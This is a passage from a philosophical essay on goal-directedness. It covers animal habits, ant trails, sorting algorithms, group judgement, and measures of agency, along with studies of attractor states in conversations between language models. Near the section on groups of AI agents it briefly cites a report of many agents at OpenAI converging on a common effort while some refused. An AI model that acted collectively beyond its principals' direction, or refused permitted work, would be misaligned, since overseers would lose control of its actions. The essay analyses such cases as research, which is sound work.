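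Okasha objected that behaviour fits too many goals, and pressing a lever fits both the goal of lowering the lever and that of getting the food. The devaluation test still helps distinguish these goals, though the rat's persistence does not. If the rat presses less once the food is bad, getting the food was at least part of its goal. If it presses just as much, lowering the lever is the more plausible goal. Similarly, the driver's habit can have the old house, but not his comfort, as its end.

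The psychological sense is more demanding, but still much less demanding than intention in Bratman's sense. A rat can use the value of food to choose between a lever and a chain without committing to either in advance.

### Habits nested under goals

Barandiaran and Rama try to fit habits and goals into one theory. They compare a habit to a riverbed that deepens as water flows through it and then channels more water. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. An agent needs a web of habits that depend on one another, organised by goals at several levels.

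For example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in her favourite glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can get either in more than one way. She tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop before she finds ginger ale in a café. If the café had none, she would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to meet the need behind it, such as quenching her thirst or feeling at ease among strangers. The attractor that guides her therefore changes each time she succeeds or gives up.

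Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for behaviour to be directed at a goal. *Initiation* requires the behaviour to start depending on the goal, though it may do so gradually. If you come across a 50-euro note on a walk, your walk was not directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is. *Execution* adds Nagel's two tests, persistence and plasticity. *Termination* requires that an agent move on to something else after it succeeds, and that after a failure it should adjust, try another means, or turn to something that makes sense given its other goals.

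Repetition can be evidence for or against goal-directedness. Someone who knocks on a door five times may be trying to get an answer with each knock. A soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun is repeating the action blindly. To tell the two cases apart, one has to see whether the person stops once the door opens or the gun turns out to be empty.

Barandiaran and Rama's main case is a mistake that infants of about 8 to 12 months make. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant looks for it at A. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between two attractors, one from the practised movement towards A and one from a short-term memory of the toy at B. Infants make fewer mistakes if they stand up for the B trials, which is hard to explain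 if they simply have a false belief about where the toy is. They also correct their course if the box at A moves while they are moving towards it, so the search is more than a fixed movement.

There is much less evidence about termination, although the paper treats this requirement as perhaps the most critical. Infants look at the adults more after failing to find the toy, which suggests that they notice the failure. But the paper reports little published evidence of what infants do next if nobody restarts the trial, and relies on personal communications from experimenters, who said that some infants then search at B.

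There is also some tension in how the theory treats habits. At one point it describes the goal of a raw habit as repeating or sustaining itself. A person who compulsively checks a locked door sustains his habit very well, yet the theory uses him as an example of blind repetition. It would be more consistent to say that such a habit has a tendency but no goal. The theory also ties goals to an agent's self-maintenance, which would exclude many machines whatever they did, but its three requirements are useful even for systems that do not maintain themselves.

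### Conversations that drift towards bliss

Language models show regularities when their output becomes their input. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's behaviour and safety, describes conversations between two instances of the model that were given only an open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

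Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share of open-ended conversations that reach it at about 100%, but the company's figure of 90 to 100% is for an earlier stage, when the conversation turns to the subject of consciousness. The model reached the state less often in automated tests that gave it tasks or roles, including harmful ones. About 13% of those conversations got there within 50 turns.

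*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025) suggests an explanation that doesn't require a goal. Training for friendliness and curiosity may have made the model lean slightly towards such themes, and small biases accumulate when it talks to a copy of itself. If each reply made a theme 10% more prominent than the message before, the theme would be about 17 times as prominent after 30 replies. The growth would have to level off eventually, but nothing in the process needs to aim for the level it reaches.

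When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as joyous. This is only weak evidence that it was aiming at that state, because a system can praise a result it did nothing to bring about, just as a person can be pleased to find 50 euros they weren't looking for.

Later work shows that the pattern is neither universal nor limited to one company. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran conversations of 60 messages between copies of seven models, five for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The paper suggests that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not the characteristics of a particular model. But three of the seven models mostly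 stayed out of it in the same set-up, so the model must matter as well. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which phase each conversation had reached, so a check by human readers would be useful.)

Newer Claude models seem to settle into different end states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of results from 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models, reports that the most common topic was performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46% of conversations) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about half). Its *Section 7* reports that half of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and that 55% ended in coherent discussions that circled back on themselves, without degenerating into emoji. If these figures are right, differences between models changed the end state within about a year.

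### What a different partner does

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied more ordinary conversations, in which pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Ko and Geiping turned every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages fell in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The regions also appeared without the roles of supporter and opponent, and selected debates returned to similar regions when repeated with new random numbers.

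They then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its own region towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means the whole distance. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. On average, the two models' final messages were about 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself, but most models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner.

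These results show that the end regions are reproducible and that some are harder to leave than others. They don't yet show that a model returns after a disturbance, because the partner replies at every turn and so the disturbance never stops. To test this, the researchers could replace the partner with a copy of the first model halfway through and see whether the conversation moves back to that model's own region.

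### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording usually began to alternate rather than moving further and further from the original. In one example, a rule in the US Senate "serves as a safeguard" in round seven, "acts as a protection" in round eight, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round nine.

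The researchers scored this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. They calculated the share of the text that needs editing to turn one version into the other, averaged it over all rounds and subtracted the average from 1. A perfect two-step cycle therefore scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone does not prove a cycle. The better evidence is that versions from even rounds resembled one another more than they resembled versions from odd rounds.

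The cycles continued when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each time and when they alternated between four models. The cycles also continued as the temperature was raised, until the output became nonsense. In another test, the researchers edited 5% of the text after every round. The score was 0.77 without edits, 0.73 when they substituted synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and 0.62 when they swapped words around.

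This attractor is very persistent, but the model probably doesn't have the goal of returning to its earlier wording, because each prompt in the basic experiment contains only the latest version and an instruction to rephrase it. If a sentence has two especially likely phrasings, rephrasing either one produces the other. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version, so that it had to avoid two wordings, the cycle grew to three steps. The cycle therefore seems to be a by-product of following each prompt. If the model has a goal here, it is to produce a different wording, which it does every time.

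### Tests that could separate goals from regularities

A conversation between two instances of a language model is less clear-cut, because each instance sees everything that both have written and could in principle steer towards a state several turns away.

Inserting a question about gardening halfway through and seeing whether the conversation returns to cosmic unity would only show whether there is an attractor, since a marble in a bowl also returns after being pushed. Blocking the usual route would be more informative. If the software deleted all emoji and Sanskrit, for example, the instances might find other ways to reach the same state, or they might talk about something else.

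In a variation Anthropic has already run, the instances could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before anything that looked like bliss. If bliss had been their goal, one would expect them to continue until they reached it. The option to leave may have made an early goodbye more likely, as it would in a polite conversation between people. Still, the result suggests that they reach bliss partly because the experiment doesn't let them leave. It also makes the long exchanges of emoji look less like a failure to move on from success, since the instances had nothing else to do in the original set-up.

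A devaluation test on these conversations faces a problem that Adams and Dickinson did not have. A lever press is separate from the food it produces, but a blissful conversation consists of the very messages that lead to it. Telling the model to avoid mysticism would suppress the response directly, like punishing the rat for pressing. One way round this would be to test the choice of opening topic:

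1. Establish that conversations that open with consciousness usually end in bliss, and that those that open with gardening usually do not.
2. Tell some instances that conversations ending in near-silence and emoji are useless to the people who read them. Give other instances the same information about conversations that end in recipes.
3. Check that each group has registered this, by asking it to rate finished conversations.
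4. Let new pairs choose their opening topic, and compare the groups.

If the first group avoided consciousness from the start, its choice of topic would depend on the value of what the topic leads to. If it still opened with consciousness but left out the emoji at the end, the bliss would look more like the 50-euro note.

Agents that use tools are easier to test, because their actions have separate results. Suppose a company's agent looks up the purchase history of every customer who writes in, because the history shows whether a warranty applies. The experimenter then adds a notice elsewhere in the agent's files that the warranty dates in that database are wrong, but doesn't instruct it to stop the lookups. The experimenter checks that the agent can report this, makes the database return nothing for a while, and counts the lookups. A second agent reads a similar notice about a database it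 doesn't use. If the first agent looks up fewer histories than the second, its lookups are goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. This would be true even if the agent were only predicting what a sensible clerk would do, because the definition concerns what controls the action. The experimenter could also vary the number of earlier lookups in the agent's context or training to find out whether practice makes it less sensitive to the notice, as practice did for Adams's rats.

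## Goal-directed wholes with no central planner

An ant trail grows stronger each time an ant uses it, much as a habit grows stronger each time an animal repeats a response. One ant's walk therefore changes where later ants go. In this way, a colony can settle on the shorter of two routes to food without any ant comparing them.

### How ants find the shorter branch

Argentine ants lay *pheromone*, a chemical that attracts other ants, as they walk. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, described how this produces shortcuts. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, report experiments in which a nest was connected to food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. In most of the 14 experiments where both branches were available from the start, the colony chose the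 shorter one.

Suppose two ants leave the nest together, one on each branch, and the short branch takes one minute to walk while the long one takes two. After two minutes, the ant on the short branch has been to the food and back, so it has marked that branch twice. The ant on the long branch has just reached the food and has marked its branch once. An ant that leaves the nest now meets more pheromone on the short branch, and so does the ant at the food when it turns for home.

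A small lead in pheromone can grow quickly. If the probability of taking a branch is proportional to the square of the amount of pheromone on it, a branch with 60% of the pheromone attracts 69% of the ants, and one with 80% attracts 94%. An ant only has to detect which branch smells stronger, and doesn't need to represent the length of either branch or the route the colony will settle on.

In another 18 experiments, the researchers added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colonies kept using the long branch. Few ants tried the new branch, so little pheromone built up there, and the old trail evaporated too slowly for the ants to switch. (Computer scientists who use artificial ants to plan delivery routes make the pheromone evaporate faster.) Foraging favours whichever branch the ants mark first, so the colony's goal is more plausibly to bring in food than to find a short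 route.

Colonies adjust better in other respects, such as how they divide work. Bonabeau and colleagues describe a model in which a worker takes up a task when the signals that it needs doing exceed her own threshold, and doing the task reduces those signals. If many nurses die, for example, unfed larvae produce stronger signals until foragers, who have higher thresholds for nursing, begin to nurse. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, but no single part of the colony contains the set point.

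### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one large cell that crawls by changing shape, so it has no separate members to coordinate. Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported in *Intelligence* (2000) that it can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. According to the BBC, the maze covered 30 square centimetres and had four possible routes. The researchers put pieces of slime mould in it. The organism normally spreads to fill the available space, but when they placed food at two exits, it withdrew from the rest of the maze and connected the food by the shortest route.

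A follow-up, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), reported that the parts in dead ends shrank first, and then the shortest remaining tube outlasted the others. The paper suggested that interacting rhythms within the cell might explain this.

The researchers thought the organism showed a primitive form of intelligence, but it already occupied every route when the food arrived, so it only had to withdraw from the longer ones. More electric current also flows along the route with the least resistance, and people don't usually call that problem-solving. It would be better evidence of a goal if the same cell reconnected its food after an experimenter cut the tube or blocked the route.

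### Why weak emergence adds no force

The trail and the tube are examples of *weak emergence*. Bedau (1997) called a feature of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and their surroundings, but we can derive it only by simulating the parts step by step. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that a higher-level phenomenon be reducible in principle to lower-level ones. A *strongly* emergent phenomenon would not be reducible even in principle.

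A programmer can simulate the bridge by writing rules for how an ant lays and follows pheromone, without mentioning short branches. Most of the simulated traffic will still end up on the short branch. If the colony exerted a force of its own, some real ants would turn in directions that the pheromone, their bodies and chance could not explain. The trail influences the ants only through the pheromone each one detects.

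Bourrat and Barron propose a test for whether a biological system could have goals. A system passes if it can maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, as beekeepers show whenever they move a hive. A heart fails, so they would ascribe any goal to the animal it belongs to.

They restrict the test to the goals of survival and reproduction, and it would give odd results for other goals. A worker ant that usually can't reproduce alone would be a worse candidate than her colony, even though she carries food home around obstacles. They also warn that thinking in terms of goals can mislead biologists. The old belief that worker bees existed to serve the queen obscured how workers collectively control her.

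Some biologists claim that neither physiological or developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, which is a stronger claim than weak emergence allows. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) call this claim theoretically unsound. Their objection doesn't apply to an ant trail, since the ants' behaviour explains it.

### Watson's comparison of wholes with their parts

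In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) also accepts that a mechanism may explain everything a system does. He asks whether the whole is more agential than its parts. To measure this, he takes the parts' goals as given and checks how well the whole resolves conflicts between those goals.

Suppose four friends choose between two cafés every evening. Ann and Bill's wish to sit together has strength 3, as does Cara and Dev's. Ann and Cara's wish has strength 1, as does Bill and Dev's. They never discuss it, and each goes to the café that better satisfies his or her own wishes.

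If Ann and Bill are in one café and Cara and Dev in the other, the satisfied wishes add up to 6 out of a possible 8. Nobody will move, because anyone who moved alone would lose 3 and gain 1. The group is stuck, like a ball in a small hollow halfway down a hill.

Now suppose Ann and Cara have grown closer, and their wish to sit together has strength 4. Ann leaves Bill to join Cara. The total, still measured by the *original* wishes, drops from 6 to 4. But Bill is now alone and follows Ann, which raises the total to 8. (If Cara moves first, Dev follows her with the same result.) The changed relationship has led the group through a worse arrangement to a better one. Watson calls this *delayed gratification* and regards it as a mark of goal-directed behaviour, provided that the detour depends on information about the problem and isn't just a random disturbance.

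A group can acquire such relationships without a planner. In Watson's model, occasional shocks randomize the parts' states, which then settle again. Connections strengthen between parts whose states often occur together. Better arrangements are generally easier to reach from random starting points, so over many rounds the connections come to favour them, without any part needing information about how good the whole arrangement is. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) treats the model's improvement in solving problems as its goal-directed behaviour.

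The colony that kept to the long branch lacked this ability. Its ants would have had to leave a strong trail to reach a better one, and nothing in the colony's organisation made them do so.

Watson's measure works poorly for wholes that pursue an end at their parts' expense. A company might seek profit for decades while leaving its staff worse off than if they worked alone. If the staff's goal is taken to be their own welfare, the company would not be more agential than its staff by this measure. Watson accepts that the answer depends on which goals one assigns to the parts. It therefore seems better to treat his proposal as a measure of how well an organisation serves its parts, and serving its parts is only one way for a whole to have a goal.

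### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for delayed gratification in a system simple enough to leave nothing hidden. Their model was partly inspired by tadpoles, which can become frogs with a normal face even after an experimenter has scrambled their features. Ordinarily, one program sorts a list of numbers by moving them about. The researchers gave each of 100 numbers, which they called cells, its own copy of one of three rules:

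- *Bubble:* compare yourself with a neighbour and swap if the two of you are out of order.
- *Insertion:* once the cells to your left are in order, swap with your left neighbour if you are smaller.
- *Selection:* aim for the leftmost place and swap with its occupant if you are smaller; otherwise aim for the next place along.

Arrays using any of these rules sorted themselves completely. The researchers then damaged up to three cells, which either could not start a move or could not move at all. The self-sorting arrays ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions of the same methods. The best rule depended on the type of damage. With three damaged cells that others could still push aside, bubble arrays averaged 2.64 errors and selection arrays averaged 13.24. With three immovable cells, bubble arrays averaged 5.37 errors and selection arrays averaged 2.91.

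Some arrays also became less ordered before they became more ordered. The average delayed-gratification score, which reflects these setbacks and recoveries, rose from 0.24 with no damaged cells to 0.37 with three in bubble arrays, and from 1.10 to 1.19 in insertion arrays. Selection arrays showed no clear trend. The paper counts this temporary loss of order as a way of getting around obstacles, because the bubble and insertion scores were higher when there were more damaged cells.

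However, the result depends on how one measures order. In the array 2, 4, 1, 3, only one cell, the 1, is smaller than the cell on its left. Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, in which two cells are, so the array looks less sorted. But if we count every pair that is in the wrong order, neighbours or not, the number falls from three to two. Swapping two neighbours that are out of order always reduces this count by exactly one. The bubble and insertion rules make no other kind of swap, so by this measure they never move the array away from the goal, whether or not some cells are damaged, and "delayed gratification" is a generous description of what they do.

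In arrays that mixed two rules, cells with the same rule tended to gather during the sorting, even though no cell could detect another's rule. The table gives the peak share of cells that had the same type as the cell on their left. In the control runs, both types followed the same rule and differed only in label.

| Mixture | Control | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
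| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that speed may explain them, because selection cells reach their places in fewer steps and the slower cells catch up later. When the researchers allowed repeated numbers, the clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures that contained selection cells, which fits this explanation.

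"Unexpected competencies" fairly describes how well the arrays cope with damage. The clustering was also unexpected, but "competency" implies that the cells succeed at something, and the clustering looks more like a by-product of their different speeds. The paper goes further and says that such behaviours may "aim for" a particular level of clustering. This claim would need evidence that an array returns to that level after its clusters are broken up, and that the cells' different speeds don't explain the return.

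They also mixed cells that sorted into increasing order with cells that sorted into decreasing order. Three such mixtures settled at about 43%, 74% and 38% sorted, so parts with incompatible goals can reach a stable state that meets neither goal.

### When consistent members make an inconsistent group

People, unlike numbers, can notice such conflicts and agree on a procedure for handling them. *Mind Everywhere* counts social groups among possible agents, to the extent that their parts are integrated to achieve the group's goals. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit show why this integration can be difficult even when every member is reasonable.

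Suppose a village committee will build a footbridge if and only if the village needs one and can afford it. The three members vote as follows:

| | Needed? | Affordable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member answers consistently, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The committee holds that the bridge is needed, that it is affordable, and that these are reason enough to build it, yet it votes against building. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. It resembles the circular preferences that a board of directors can reach by majority vote, but here the conflict is between judgements rather than preferences.

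A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet all of these conditions for linked questions like the committee's:

1. It works for any consistent set of answers the members might give.
2. It treats all members equally.
3. It settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.
4. It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

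A group that wants consistent answers to every question therefore has to give up another condition. The committee could vote only on need and cost and derive the decision from the results, but it would then build a bridge that two of its three members oppose. It could vote only on whether to build, which would leave it without agreed reasons for its decision. Or it could take a trial vote, notice the conflict and ask the members which answer to change.

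Under the first procedure, a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. This doesn't require a separate group mind, because the members' votes and the procedure fully determine the group's judgement. But someone has to set up the procedure and follow it, so members who each have a unified set of judgements don't automatically form a unified group. An ant colony doesn't face this dilemma, because its trail isn't a judgement that could contradict another.

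### Groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents can resemble either the colony or the committee. Suppose a hundred agents repair software and record their successful fixes in a shared file. A quick fix gets into the file early, other agents copy it, and their reports of success make it more prominent. The group may settle on that fix without any agent having compared it with the alternatives, and may keep using it after a better one appears. We can explain this without attributing an intention to the group.

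Suppose three agents decide by majority vote whether to release a program, which they should do only if it works and is secure. If both are true, and each agent independently judges each question correctly 80% of the time, their votes will be inconsistent in the same way as the committee's about 10% of the time. The group releases the program 80% of the time if it votes on each question and derives the decision from the results, but only 70% of the time if it votes directly on release. However, if the program works but is insecure, voting on each question wrongly approves the release about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for a direct vote.

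Running the same model three times doesn't remove the problem, because the copies may have read different files and each samples its answers at random. Their mistakes are also less likely to be independent than the calculation assumes, so the actual figures could be higher or lower.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit METR, describes an incident at OpenAI in which many agents joined a common effort and some refused. The common effort is evidence that the agents' actions converged on an end, but not that the group had judgements or an intention. The refusals don't rule out a group intention either, since a committee can carry out a decision that some members reject.

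Testing how a group handles a conflict would give more informative evidence. An experimenter could tell one of the three reviewing agents, after they approve a release, that the security test was faulty. If that agent passes on the news and the group withdraws its approval, the group has some means of keeping its judgements and actions consistent. If the agent changes its mind but the release goes ahead, the group lacks such a means in this case, however well its members cooperate. The experimenter should also replace some agents with new copies halfway through, to find out whether the group's decision lasts without them. Neither test would settle who is responsible for the release.

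## Attributing and measuring goals from behaviour

The goals of an ant colony, a committee or a mouse usually have to be inferred from behaviour alone, and the same behaviour fits many goals. Philosophers have tried to say when behaviour is good enough evidence of a goal, and AI researchers have tried to measure how strong that evidence is.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you use the laws of physics and what you know about the thing's materials. From the *design stance*, you assume it will do what it is designed to do, so you don't have to open an alarm clock to predict when it will ring. From the *intentional stance*, you work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing chess against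 a computer expects it to take her undefended queen, although she knows nothing about its program.

The design stance predicts what a clock will do by assuming it works as designed. This avoids a great deal of physics, but the predictions fail if the clock is broken. The intentional stance predicts a chess computer's moves by assuming it will choose good ones, which takes even less work but fails if the computer plays badly.

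People also adopt the intentional stance when it predicts nothing. Viewers in an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel watched simple shapes move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding because of fairly superficial features of its replies. One proposed evolutionary explanation is that mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates this tendency from the question of whether the description is warranted. Dennett considers it warranted only if the predictions come true.

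### Real patterns and useful fictions

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrated this with pictures made of black and white dots. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in regular stripes, except that a faulty printer has got one dot in ten wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but saying "stripes ten dots wide" and listing the mistakes takes only about 420 bits in the most efficient code. If the printer got half the dots wrong at random, describing the stripes would save no bits and there would be no pattern.

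Daniel Dennett thought goals and beliefs are patterns in behaviour. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined a Martian who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, and her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way. An eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction by tracking an enormous number of particles, but he would have no idea how the eavesdropper did it so easily. He would also miss the pattern in the possible journeys, which all end at the house even if a road is closed.

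Some philosophers instead think that goals are useful fictions. On their view, "the mouse wants cheese" is strictly false, because nothing in the mouse is a want, but it is convenient to talk as if it were true. AI researchers who cite Dennett often mention only that the stance is useful, which makes his view sound like this one. But the Martian can already predict everything, so the stance is of no use to him. If goals were only useful fictions, he would be missing nothing, whereas Dennett thinks he is missing a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it.

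Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, so nobody could find it by taking the ring apart, yet claims about where it is can be true or false. A fictionalist can reply that this only shows how useful some fictions are, so the dispute is partly about the word "real". For measuring goals, it matters more that, on Dennett's account, an observer can be wrong about whether the pattern is there.

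Dennett's account allows for more than one pattern. He accepted that two observers might describe the same person differently, each making errors in different places, and that there might be no further fact that settles who is right. So someone can believe that goals are real patterns and still doubt that a system always has one true goal.

### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the choice between stances a calculation. In its simulation, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the *device* hypothesis, the triangle reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". On the *agent* hypothesis, it is trying to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a step that is best for getting there. Both hypotheses allow for mistakes.

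Each hypothesis gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the rules or goals that the hypothesis allows. If *A* is the probability under the agent hypothesis and *D* the probability under the device hypothesis, and an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that it is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The table shows −ln *D* and −ln *A* for several paths. A lower number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

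| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

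For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that wanders on its way there also counts as an agent, so the method doesn't require agents to be perfectly rational.

The triangle's goal changes when it turns from one balloon to another. If the observer assumes that an agent has one goal throughout, the triangle looks like a very incompetent agent, and the device hypothesis explains its path better. The agent hypothesis explains the path much better than the device hypothesis once the observer allows occasional changes of goal. A method that assumes a single, fixed goal can therefore mistake a system with changing goals for one with none.

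Another weakness is that the calculation compares only two explanations, even when both are poor. This is why it gives a randomly moving triangle a 92% probability of being a device. The result also depends on the list of goals. A triangle whose goal was to run in circles would count as a device, because that goal is not among the four listed. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

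Their informal examples are close to Dennett's idea of short descriptions. Newton's laws directly predict the curve a falling stone follows, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain that curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo included a network that could play well without searching ahead. A full description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

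### Whether it would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of choosing actions if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. But it stops the water as well as a plug would, so its behaviour alone might suggest that it has the goal of doing so. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues think that methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which use only a system's actual behaviour, could mistake the rock for an agent.

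Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3.

An experimenter can now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, let the mouse learn this over many trials, and see whether it starts to choose left. She can also leave the cheese where it was and change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that is after the cheese should then choose left to end up on the right.

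The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. This is like the devaluation test, but it changes what an action leads to instead of what the result is worth.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a trained AI system as an agent if its rule for choosing actions is fixed, but they do count the training process that produced it. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from whatever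 created them.

The thermostat is still goal-directed in the minimal sense, since it keeps a room warm in changing weather. So the causal test requires something more, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls "functional agency", a term meant to set aside whether the system has experiences. The result can also depend on how long the experimenter waits, since a well-practised rat may keep pressing for a while after the lever stops producing food.

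Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies which agent makes each decision and what goal it serves. One assumption is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, which few people do. Another is that each agent's decisions and goals are connected. If a system made some decisions for one goal and others for an unrelated goal, the procedure's experiments could not distinguish it from two separate agents. The procedure therefore presupposes an answer to whether one agent can have several unrelated goals.

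### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on whether a system is goal-directed with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The score measures how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, you first choose a utility function *U*, which says how good each outcome would be. You then need to know how something that pursued *U* would behave, and this depends on how competent it is. For each level of competence, the researchers use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. (Randomness is what "entropy" measures here.) For a single decision, the probability of option *d* in situation *s* is then

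*p*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / the sum of exp(β*U*(*d′*, *s*)) over all options *d′*

This is the softmax formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/τ. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The score is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln *p*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of options and the average is over what the system actually does. The first term is higher the better the hypothesis predicts the choice, and the second is what random guessing would achieve. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

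Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse can smell which. It goes to the cheese 90% of the time. Let *U* be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

1. The predicted probability of going to the cheese is exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).
2. The best prediction is 0.9, since that is how often the mouse goes there. This requires exp(2β) = 9, so β = ln 3, or about 1.1.
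3. The average of ln *p* is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.
4. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.693.
5. The score is −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.37.

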